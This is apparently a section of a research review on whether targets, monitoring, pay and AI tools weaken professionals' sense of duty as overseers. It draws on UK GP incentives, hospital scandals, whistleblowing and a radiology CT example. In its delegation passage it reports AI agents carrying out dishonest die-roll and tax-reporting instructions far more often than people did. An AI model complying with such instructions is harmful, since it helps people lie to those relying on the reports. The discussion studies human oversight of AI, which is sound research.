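### What this means for the second premise

In 2000, Frey and Jegen considered the evidence for crowding out compelling. The evidence now seems to support a narrower conclusion, that incentives can weaken the motives behind unpaid good conduct. The second premise is therefore true as worded, at least for incentives. The best support comes from experiments on interest in a task, Chao's replicated finding, and the hidden costs of control that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues confirmed. The day-care study is a striking example of an incentive backfiring, but it is less certain that a norm was lost.

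Incentives that do more harm than good appear to be uncommon, but the harm can be large, as it was among the Haifa parents and perhaps among the students who were paid 1% of the donations they collected. Both cases involved small sums in a setting where people had previously dealt with one another without money. Partial crowding out, in which an incentive works less well than it should, may be much more common, but few of these studies could have detected it. Where researchers have found damage, it seems to last for weeks or months, though hardly any studies have followed people for years.

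This evidence gives the CT team little reason to expect that a modest bonus would destroy the radiologists' sense of duty, and no assurance that it would improve their reading. Nearly all of the evidence concerns payments and fines, but the hospital in the example may never pay its radiologists extra. In that case, its metrics could weaken their sense of duty only through targets, monitoring and the judgement of managers.

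## Professional duty under targets and monitoring

Doctors and civil servants resemble the CT team more closely than blood donors or parents who pick up their children late. They are skilled, they earn most of their pay whether or not they take extra care, and outsiders can seldom tell how well they did the most important part of the job. Governments have set targets for both groups and monitored them for decades, so their experience is the closest evidence on the argument's first premise, that oversight depends partly on motives nobody measures or pays for.

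### Duty, contract, habit and fear of blame

A radiologist might read a clear scan to the end because her contract requires it, because she always has, because she fears blame for a missed bleed, or because she thinks she owes the patient a proper reading. Only the last of these motives is professional duty. On an ordinary day, all four lead to the same reading, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. The contract stops motivating her where the hospital can't check, a new screen layout can break the habit, and fear of blame ends where nobody could trace the error to her. Duty should still motivate her in all of these cases, though it may not when she is exhausted.

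A harder case is a reviewer who checks every scan thoroughly, but only because a patient could sue her. She is a good overseer by any measure the hospital has. But she would stop being thorough if the hospital's insurer agreed to cover any claim in full, so she isn't acting from duty. Her case counts against the first premise, because a legal penalty fully explains her care. A hospital staffed with such reviewers might seem not to need duty.

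Radiologists are more exposed to liability than most workers, because the hospital keeps the images and an expert can later point to a missed bleed. But courts in many countries judge a professional largely by what competent colleagues would have done. If most radiologists come to only glance at scans the tool has left unmarked, glancing may become the legal standard, and a reviewer who fears only a lawsuit will start glancing too. Liability therefore keeps her careful only as long as enough of her colleagues follow a norm of careful reading for other reasons.

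### Paying family doctors for measured care

In April 2004, the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors for measured care on an unusually large scale. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a practice earned points for meeting indicators of good care, such as the share of diabetic patients whose blood pressure it had checked. The scheme raised doctors' incomes by 25%, according to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?* An average practice could earn up to £41,250 for clinical care in the first year and £68,750 in the second.

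Tim Doran and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, used the records of 148 English practices to follow 42 activities from 2001 to 2007, 23 of them rewarded by the scheme. They compared each activity with a projection of its earlier trend. In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before, and then they levelled off. The 19 unrewarded activities kept to their trend in the first year but had fallen below it by 2006–07.

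Care can improve and still fall below its trend. Suppose 50% of patients received some unrewarded check in 2001, and the share was rising by 2 points a year. The projection for 2007 would be 62%. A practice that reached 59% would be giving more of this care than in 2001 but would be 3 points below the projection. Researchers need several years of earlier data to make such a projection. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, and the quantitative part of their review included only studies with at least three measurements before a change and three after it.

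The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that doctors shifted effort to rewarded care, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. Consultations are short, so a doctor who spends part of one on rewarded checks has less time for everything else. Weaker motivation could explain the shortfall too, as could changes in record-keeping, since doctors have less reason to record a check that earns nothing. The projections may also have been too high, because progress tends to slow as a practice approaches 100%. Doran and colleagues describe the harm to unrewarded care as small.

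Their results are better evidence about the first premise than about crowding out. Most of the 42 activities were already improving before the scheme began rewarding some of them in 2004, and the unrewarded ones kept improving afterwards. Guidelines and the prospect of an audit probably explain some of this, but doctors were clearly doing much careful work without being paid specifically for it.

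### What happened when the rewards stopped

In 2014, the health service removed the rewards for some indicators and kept them for others. Mark Minchin and colleagues, in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018), compared 12 indicators that lost their rewards with 6 that kept them, using complete records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Documented quality fell on all 12 indicators in the first year. The largest falls were in health advice, one of them by 62 percentage points. The Jersey Evening Post reported that all 12 were still lower three years later. The reductions in clinical checks ranged from 9.2% for thyroid tests in patients with an underactive thyroid to 37.5% for a blood-sugar test in patients with serious mental illness. Four of the six indicators that kept their rewards showed no clinically important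 change.

Much of the fall in recorded advice was probably a change in record-keeping. A doctor who still tells patients to exercise but no longer ticks the box looks the same in the data as one who has stopped giving the advice. The fall in laboratory testing is harder to explain this way, because a test normally leaves a result whether or not the doctor is rewarded for it. Minchin and colleagues therefore conclude that removing the rewards also changed the care patients received.

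Neither result shows that doctors had lost a motive, because ending a reward also ends its price effect. A fall below the level before the scheme would be better evidence, but even then doctors might have taken the end of the reward as a sign that experts no longer thought the test important.

Other withdrawals had different results. The health service stopped rewarding eight activities in 2006 and 2011, and performance on them stayed generally stable, but related indicators still partly rewarded the same care. Scotland abandoned the entire scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries and found that after a year Scotland had fallen behind on 12 of 16 indicators. Recorded control of blood pressure also worsened, although some of that decline may reflect patients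 whose blood pressure nobody had recorded.

*Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks for people with serious mental illness* found that rates of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks changed immediately when the health service stopped paying doctors extra for them, and again when it reintroduced the payments. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that paid habits outlast the payment, and it is also what we would expect from an ordinary response to a financial incentive.

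Practices in Tower Hamlets, in east London, provide a gentler test. Local health commissioners let them leave the national scheme without losing income and join a local one that promoted more holistic care, and 29 of the 36 practices did so. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found a small but statistically significant reduction afterwards in performance on the national scheme's measures. The doctors apparently kept doing most of what that scheme had rewarded, perhaps out of duty or habit, and perhaps because the local scheme rewarded some of the same care. The comparison covers only one year before and one year after the change, and the practices chose whether to leave.

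### Monitoring civil servants

A government can manage skilled staff by watching them closely or by leaving them to use their judgement. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared these approaches in the Nigerian civil service. They used independent engineers' assessments of how far 4,700 public projects had progressed, and surveyed the organisations responsible about how they managed their staff. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

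In the 2013 version of the paper, organisations one standard deviation higher on autonomy had completion rates 18% higher, while those one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring had rates 14% lower. The civil service never started 38% of the projects. The International Growth Centre (2017) reports a similar pattern in Ghana and warns that civil service reforms built on stronger incentives could backfire. It recommends giving officials more autonomy for complex tasks.

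However, these management practices were not randomly assigned. A ministry may monitor its officials more closely because they are already failing to finish projects, and give them more autonomy when they are doing well. The published paper therefore describes its findings as associations. A similar result in Ghana makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Nigeria, but performance could be influencing management in both countries.

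Even if monitoring did reduce completion, the officials may have cared about their work as much as before. The 2013 version attributes the pattern to officials having several tasks and poorly targeted incentives, and to managers judging performance subjectively. The drop could be another case of shifted effort, as when an official neglects a half-built clinic to prepare a report that her superior will notice. The hidden costs of control that Falk and Kosfeld found in the laboratory could also be part of the explanation, but we can't tell from completion rates why an official worked less.

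### Targets at Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in central England suffered neglect that many staff could see. Some went without food, water or help to reach the toilet, and some lay for hours in soiled sheets. Robert Francis chaired the public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital. In 2013 he reported that the trust had pursued national waiting-time targets, financial balance and the more independent status of a "foundation trust" at the expense of acceptable care.

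One of those targets required emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the department, told the inquiry that senior nurses had pressed staff to record false waiting times, and that colleagues threatened her after she complained. The false times made the target less useful as a measure. The target also put Donnelly in conflict with colleagues whose approval would normally support a careful nurse.

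The Stafford inquiry could question witnesses and read internal documents, so it could trace how the neglect came about. The case refutes the idea that trained doctors and nurses will always protect patients whatever their managers want. It doesn't show how often targets do such damage, or that targets alone caused it at Stafford. Every emergency department in England had the same four-hour target, and most hospitals did not neglect patients on this scale. Stafford also had too few nurses and a board that paid little attention to complaints. Some of its staff may have stopped caring, but others were overworked or afraid, and the inquiry could not measure how much each of these contributed.

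### When figures expose what colleagues hid

Numbers also helped expose the neglect at Stafford. In 2007, published statistics showed that more of its patients were dying than expected. Managers blamed errors in how the hospital coded cases, but further warnings in the mortality data led the regulator to investigate the following year.

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, measurement exposed a failure that professional loyalty had helped to hide. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who arrived in 1988, noticed that heart operations on babies took unusually long and that many of the babies died. He began to compile figures and raised his concerns with senior colleagues, but the operations continued for years. Ian Kennedy's public inquiry reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one had died after heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than would be expected in a typical unit. Kennedy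 described a "club culture" that left too much power with too few people, but he stressed that the staff were not bad people and cared about their patients.

Leaving oversight to professional duty has a serious problem. A doctor may feel obliged to her colleagues as well as her patients, and when the two obligations conflict, loyalty to colleagues can keep her quiet. Not embarrassing a colleague is a social norm, just as reading every scan is. If an AI tool and its statistics weakened that loyalty, patients would probably benefit.

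It also mattered what the figures measured. Bolsin counted deaths, which matter in themselves and which a surgeon can't easily misreport. The four-hour target at Stafford relied on recorded times, which staff could falsify and which gave managers little information about the treatment. Measurement worked as a check at Bristol because Bolsin's conscience prompted him to collect the figures. He did so without reward and against the wishes of powerful colleagues, and he eventually left to work in Australia.

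### Paying people to speak up

Speaking up is a form of oversight, because an overseer who finds a fault often has to persuade somebody else to act on it. Governments can encourage people to report wrongdoing by paying for reports, punishing silence, imposing a legal duty to report, or protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared these methods in *The incentives matrix* (2010), using experimental surveys in which employees read about misconduct at work and said how they would respond.

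They found that money mattered most to people who did not consider the misconduct very wrong. When people had strong moral objections, a reward could be unnecessary or could even make them less willing to report. This fits Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, in which an incentive does the most damage among people with the strongest motives. An offer of money may lead people to think about what they could gain or lose by reporting instead of whether it is right, and people who report an employer usually have a lot to lose. The study relied on survey answers and did not observe actual reporting.

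The behavioural evidence is more favourable to rewards. In a laboratory experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), participants could report misconduct that benefited a firm and harmed the public. Financial rewards made reports significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out people's motivation to report because of how others would judge them. The size of the reward may still matter. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan suggest that rewards can be too small to prompt anyone to report, or so large that they become counterproductive.

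Butler and colleagues also found that expecting to be judged by others made people more likely to report when the public knew about the harm, and less likely when it did not. This is discouraging for the CT team, because the department's figures have improved and most of the radiologist's colleagues therefore see no harm in signing unmarked scans after a glance. If she complains, they may regard her as a nuisance, even if they would have praised the same complaint after a well-known death.

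### Two resignations in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that he gave up his equity in the company to leave. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that he left two months before it would have vested. His decision not to wait suggests that money was not his only concern.

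Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse his colleagues of having no conscience. He later criticised Anthropic's leaders for justifying their part in the race by its consequences. In his view, people should not take part in such a race even if it is inevitable (凤凰网, 2026, *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic*, in Chinese).

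Anthropic's staff largely accepted Coxon's account of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, replied that Coxon was right about the risk and that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei also told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the technology would end up in the wrong hands. Coxon, who left, and Hubinger, who stayed, could therefore both be acting on conscience.

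David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He called his former colleagues clever, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company hurried from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster.

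OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

If Robinson is right, good motives are not enough when the schedule leaves no time to act on them. A conscientious radiologist would face the same difficulty under a demanding turnaround target. Robinson's account is one former employee's view, and OpenAI disputes its implication.

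Resignation is a limited check on a company. Coxon and Robinson could warn the public, but they could not stop a launch by leaving, and each company lost someone who was willing to object. In the week Robinson left, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its own safety tests, according to Constantin. Formal testing could stop a launch where resignation could not, although people still had to design the tests honestly and act on the results.

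A company can also try to recruit people with the right motives. Amodei worried that some employees were joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and Mills reported in August that the company was asking job candidates a blunt question about money. High pay can change who applies, and an interview question is a weak defence because an ambitious candidate can guess the right answer.

### How much oversight depends on duty

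The first premise is true as worded. Bolsin's figures and Donnelly's complaint were oversight that no employer had paid for or measured, and British doctors gave a good deal of care that earned them no points. But nobody knows how much of an ordinary overseer's checking depends on professional duty. The famous cases come from people who spoke up, and people who noticed a problem but said nothing rarely appear in any record. Doctors in the British scheme also did fewer of some useful tests once payment for them stopped, so duty was not enough to sustain all of their work.

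The evidence for the second premise is weaker among professionals than in the experiments on charity and games. None of these studies separates a loss of motivation from other explanations. A shift in effort can explain what happened to unrewarded care in Britain, and perhaps to unfinished projects in Nigeria. Changes in record-keeping probably explain much of the fall in recorded health advice. If the CT team reads scans less carefully under a target for turnaround times, the hospital should first suspect that the target has taken up the radiologists' time, and relax the target before concluding that they no longer care.

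## What happens to helpfulness, honesty and trust when AI is deployed

The argument's third premise needs an explanation of how deploying an AI tool could change a radiologist's motives, since the tool is neither a payment nor a fine. There are four plausible explanations. The hospital may use an algorithm to evaluate her work. She may set a goal, let a machine decide how to reach it, and feel less bound by rules she would follow if she acted herself. The tool may take over the part of the job that interested her. Or she may feel less responsible for each scan because she thinks she shares that responsibility with the tool. Her attention may also fall because the tool is almost always right, but that need not involve her motives.

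### When an algorithm judges the work

A hospital can install a CT tool without scoring the people who use it, but software that records who opened which scan, and for how long, makes scoring easy. Companies such as Amazon and Uber already use algorithms to oversee their drivers.

*Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 participants. People were less inclined to help others when an algorithm, rather than a person, carried out management tasks. *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) describes a field experiment by the same researchers, who paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated one randomly chosen group, and a person did the same for the other. The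 researchers then asked all the workers for advice to help others write good slogans. Workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse, but the quality of the two groups' slogans did not differ significantly.

A company that judged these workers by their slogans would have noticed nothing. The slogan is like the signed report in the CT department, and the advice is like the ten minutes an older radiologist spends showing a newcomer what a faint bleed looks like.

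Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that people managed by algorithms come to see others more as objects. In another experiment, participants read about a workplace where a manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. The algorithm reduced their willingness to help when the manager used it to evaluate performance, but not when the manager used it to plan and schedule work. On this evidence, a tool that only decides which scan comes next is less worrying than one that scores the person reading the scans, and having a human manager deliver the score would not remove the problem. Their survey of transport and logistics workers is somewhat encouraging, because the link between algorithmic management and unhelpfulness was weaker where workers had regular contact with one another.

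People can also put less effort into the task itself when an algorithm judges their work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write messages encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would rate their message and others that an AI would. In both cases, some volunteers could also earn up to a dollar for a high rating, plus ten dollars if their message was among the 20 best. The researchers secretly timed the writing, which averaged just under five minutes among unpaid volunteers with human raters.

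The result depended on how much the volunteers cared about the cause. Abel and colleagues measured this by asking how much priority the government should give food shortages over other social problems. Among the less committed half, expecting an AI rater instead of a human one cut writing time by 36 to 40 seconds, or 11–14%. It had no detectable effect on the more committed half. Pay made people write for longer, but the difference in writing time between AI and human raters was just as large.

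This suggests that the most conscientious radiologists would withstand algorithmic scoring best, whereas Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find that payments do the most damage among people with the strongest motives. But in a threshold model, some of these radiologists might still stop reading in full once their less committed colleagues had stopped.

The contrast between the two halves may be partly luck. Across all unpaid volunteers, AI evaluation reduced writing time by only 7 seconds, well within the range of chance. If the halves were equal in size, the committed volunteers must have written for about 20 seconds longer when they expected an AI rater, and there is no obvious reason for that.

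It is also unclear whether the less committed volunteers lost a motive. They rated the AI as much worse than people at recognising an effective message, and this doubt statistically accounts for about a quarter of the lost effort. Someone who thinks the rater can't tell good work from bad has less reason to polish her message, however much she cares. Abel and colleagues think a loss of motivation explains part of the rest, but other factors could be responsible. Telling some volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would assess sympathy and emotional impact changed what they thought it rewarded, but did not restore their effort.

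The experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) come closer to the loss of autonomy that cognitive evaluation theory describes. In two of the four, students met on Zoom to invent themes and attractions for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" appeared to watch. After three minutes, the watcher told them they were not producing enough ideas. Students who believed an AI was watching criticised the surveillance more and then performed worse. In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy under an algorithm and were more inclined to resist it, but, as the theory predicts, this difference shrank when the monitoring was meant to help them develop rather than to evaluate them.

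### Workers who did not mind the machine

Two experiments from 2025 suggest the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 experienced players each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

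Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed human-defined rules paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers felt no less fairly treated and reported no detectable loss of motivation. People who received a lower rating than they had given themselves felt wronged under human managers, but the lower rating mattered much less to them under this AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people do not feel disrespected by a judgement that nobody intended.

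A second AI manager, trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents, and its workers did report less fairness and less motivation. But the difference between the two AI managers is not clear-cut. The estimated change in motivation was −0.07 under the first (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.05) and −0.14 under the second (−0.26 to −0.01), and the intervals overlap widely. The first manager may have done some harm that the experiment was too small to detect.

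Dong and colleagues do not regard their main result as good news, because workers' anger normally limits how badly a manager can treat them. Workers' silence also makes oversight harder. If a hospital's software gave radiologists low scores for reading scans slowly, their complaints would be one of the few signs that it was penalising careful work.

In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025), 244 workers earned money for themselves and a paired manager by moving on-screen sliders to an exact midpoint. In each of five rounds, either the manager or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum, below which the worker would earn nothing. Workers placed about two more sliders correctly when the manager imposed a minimum than when the manager did not, but the minimum made no difference when the algorithm decided.

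Workers who faced a minimum did equally well whether a human or an algorithm had imposed it. The difference came from workers without a minimum, who placed about two fewer sliders when a human had decided not to impose one than when an algorithm had. That gap was just short of the usual standard of significance. It seems to conflict with Sliwka's model, in which a manager's decision not to control people should encourage them. However, only the algorithm's decisions were random, because human managers chose when to impose a minimum.

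Afterwards, workers could send up to 100 points to their manager, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything. The paper's abstract ties this loss of trust to human control, but the direct comparison found no difference between human and algorithmic control. The evidence that people mind automated control less comes from exploratory questions. When a manager decided whether to impose a minimum, workers rated their motivation at 4.0 out of 5 without one and 3.4 with one. When an algorithm decided, they rated it at 3.8 either way. The algorithm was a coin toss, but the workers did not know this.

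The kind of work may explain part of the disagreement. Sliders and progress towards a pickaxe are easy to count, and people may accept that a machine can count them. Abel's volunteers and Schlund and Zitek's students produced messages and ideas, whose quality people doubt a machine can judge. Careful reading is more like writing messages, because software can't tell whether someone has read carefully. The van-rental slogans fit this explanation less well, since their quality held up under an algorithm. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite three meta-analyses of automated monitoring, which found more stress and no consistent benefit to performance.

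### Leaving the means to a machine

AI can affect people's honesty even when nobody is monitoring them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, with more than 8,000 participants. Participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, and others had a machine do it.

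| How the participant reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it in person | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose an honest, partly honest or dishonest player's data to train the machine | about half |
| Chose a setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated more when they could give a machine less explicit instructions. Telling it to report a six whenever the die shows a two is plainly ordering a lie, while moving a dial towards profit feels more like stating a preference, even if it has the same result.

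The comparison is between ways of reporting, so it does not show that delegation makes people less honest when they next act for themselves. They may hold the norm against lying as strongly as ever but not think of it when they delegate. That would still matter in a hospital. If reporting software drafts a sentence saying that the radiologist has reviewed every image, she might leave it in place after only a glance at the images, even if she would never have typed it herself. Similarly, a manager who would never tell staff to skip images might set the tool to favour speed.

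Delegating work to AI also removes people who might refuse. When the researchers asked human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, 42% complied, compared with 93% of machine agents. In a task about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Helene Donnelly was able to complain about false waiting times at Stafford because managers needed nurses to record them. Newer language models may refuse more often than those in these experiments, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Of the safeguards the researchers tried, an explicit ban on cheating in the particular task worked best, while general appeals to ethics were less effective.

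Delegating decisions to AI can also make other people less trusting and cooperative. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five standard economic games in pairs, in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one player. That player still received the money, so treating ChatGPT worse hurt a person. When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding, the share who trusted their partner fell from 74% to 62%, and the share who cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%.

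People responded in much the same way whether their partner had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT or the computer had assigned it at random. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that delegation did not crowd out people's concern for others, which suggests that people were reacting to the machine rather than punishing their partner for delegating.

People who could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as if they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate. Players in that condition delegated 41% of the time. Trust therefore stayed high when people knew least about who was deciding. An emergency physician who relies on signed reports might similarly keep trusting the signature after it no longer means that someone read the scan. If the hospital told her how its radiologists now work, she might trust the reports less but have better reason for how much she trusts them.

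### When the interesting part of the work disappears

Of AI's effects, the drop in people's interest in their work looks most like what psychologists found with rewards. In four experiments, Wu and colleagues gave more than 3,500 people office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second without it. Fortune (2025) reports that their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% when they moved to unaided work. According to the researchers' own summary, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, AI had improved both quality and efficiency on the first task.

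Wu and colleagues looked for harm after the AI help had ended, much as the psychologists withdrew a reward and then watched what people did. But Wu and colleagues asked people how they felt, and unaided writing may seem slow right after a task that took half the effort. That contrast could disappear after a night's sleep. The closest parallel for the CT team is a scan the tool can't process, which the radiologist must read alone in the middle of a shift of assisted ones.

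How people and AI divide the work seems to matter. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a passive role in the early, creative part of a writing task can reduce both people's satisfaction and the quality of the work, and stronger writers may suffer more. A radiologist who sees the AI's marks before looking at the scan is in a similarly passive position, and the most skilled radiologists may lose the most. By contrast, *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, through a stronger sense that the work is meaningful and more confidence in one's own creativity.

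Loss of interest probably explains little about how radiologists read the two-hundredth clear scan, because that scan was dull before the tool arrived. Losing interest in the difficult scans could matter more, if the pleasure of finding a faint bleed helped keep radiologists attentive through the dull ones.

### When responsibility feels shared

Unlike most of this research, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks at responsibility among people who actually check an AI. In its design workshops, participants reviewed an AI's grading of student tests. Members of one group felt they owed it to the students to have a person assess their work. One said, "Somebody should be responsible for the grade", and added that this could not be the AI. But a participant in another group felt less lonely and safer in her decisions because she could share responsibility for the outcome.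 A few workshop comments can't show which reaction is more common, or whether the participant who felt safer also checked less.

*Don't blame me* (2026) explains why sharing responsibility may be partly justified. Overseers are morally responsible for a failure only if they understood how it came about and contributed to it. Decision support that narrows what an overseer can do may make the system safer, but it also reduces her contribution. Suppose the hospital sets its software to close unmarked scans after 20 seconds. A radiologist who then feels less responsible for a missed bleed is right, and no less conscientious, because the setting has removed some of the responsibility the hospital hired her to bear.

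*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines how people oversee AI agents that carry out tasks for them. Users said they checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their confidence in the AI and their interest in the task. Most of this behaviour resembles that of Team A, whose members had sensible reasons to look less. Some accounts were more worrying. One user felt forced to rely on AI because others were using it, and another noticed that her coding skills were getting rusty. Some users had kept working with the AI without thinking about its output, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. One realised it only when the AI cited a nonexistent article, which the user said "snapped me out of it". That user started verifying things again, so the motive to check was evidently still there.

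### From managed workers to overseers

The strongest evidence for the third premise comes from experiments in which an algorithm judges people. But the participants were doing the work being judged, and none of them was checking the algorithm. An overseer might react differently because she has at least formal authority over it. For tools that only help people, the evidence is mainly what people report feeling soon after using them.

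The experiments were also short. Abel's main task took minutes, and the Minecraft and slider sessions lasted about 40 minutes. The longest follow-up came a week after the food-bank task, when Abel and colleagues told volunteers how their messages had scored and asked them for a campaign slogan. Unpaid volunteers with poor scores spent about 20% less time on the slogan if the AI had rated them than if people had. A norm in a hospital department forms over years among colleagues who know one another, and none of these experiments had such a norm to erode.

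### A direct test

A trial could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of being scored. Researchers would randomly assign radiology departments to the tool alone, algorithmic scoring of reading speed alone, both, or neither, and follow them for at least a year.

The researchers should plant scans with skull fractures as well as scans with bleeds that the tool has left unmarked. Missed bleeds alone would not be enough to measure motivation, because a radiologist with an accurate tool may have good reason to search less for them. The tool detects only bleeding, so its accuracy gives her no reason to stop looking for fractures, which she is still supposed to report. If departments with the tool start missing more fractures, reasonable reliance on it is a poor explanation. Radiologists may have lost motivation, or they may have been used to noticing fractures while searching for bleeds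 and now search less.

The researchers could test whether the norm itself had changed by asking each radiologist what share of her colleagues read unmarked scans in full, and whether anyone would object if she did not. They could also measure work that no target covers, such as calls to the ward and time spent helping juniors. An announced exam at the start and the end would show whether the radiologists had lost any skill. Half of the departments with scoring would drop it after a year, to show whether any damage outlasted the scores.

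A laboratory version would be cheaper. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a team than alone. Some people inspected circuit boards for defects by themselves, while others inspected boards that a robot had already checked. Researchers could add a type of defect that the robot does not look for, and tell the inspectors that it doesn't. This would test whether inspectors feel that responsibility for the whole board is shared, but not what happens to a norm over a year.

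The full trial would need about 680 planted fractures on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 85%, if every reading were independent. But readings within a department tend to be similar. With 60 planted fractures per department and a correlation of only 0.02 between their readings, each side would need about 25 departments. If the catch rate and norms held steady in departments with only the tool but fell wherever an algorithm scored the readers, the hospital could keep the tool and drop the scores.

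## Why people check less when an AI is almost always right

Radiologists may read unmarked scans less closely because close reading almost never changes a report. This is the main alternative to the argument's third premise, and it would explain Team A's behavior. If it is right, checking should fall just as much in a department that never had a norm of careful reading.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the economic side of this the "human-AI contracting paradox". An employer wants people to inspect an AI's work because its rare failures are expensive. But the rarer the failures are, the less likely an inspection is to find one, and the more the employer has to pay people to inspect. Cachon said that this price "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. A rational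 employer might therefore delay adopting the better tool, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, according to Wharton's summary of the research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The employer might do this even when people and the better AI together would produce the best results.

### Paying for correct answers

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of the result. For a radiologist checking the CT tool, their model has these parts:

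- *p* is the AI error rate, the probability that the tool's output on a scan is wrong;
- *e* is her effort, from 0 (she signs whatever the tool produces) to 1;
- q(e) is her catch rate, the probability that she detects and corrects an error when there is one, which reaches 1 at full effort;
- c(e) is what the effort costs her.

A report is wrong only if the tool errs and she fails to catch the error, so

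output accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If an AI tool errs on 1% of scans, accuracy is 99.5% when the person checking its scans catches half of the errors and 99% when she does nothing. An employer who can observe accuracy but not effort has only that difference of half a percentage point to judge whether she is checking.

Suppose the hospital pays her R for each correct report. In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so her expected pay minus the cost of her effort is

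R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2

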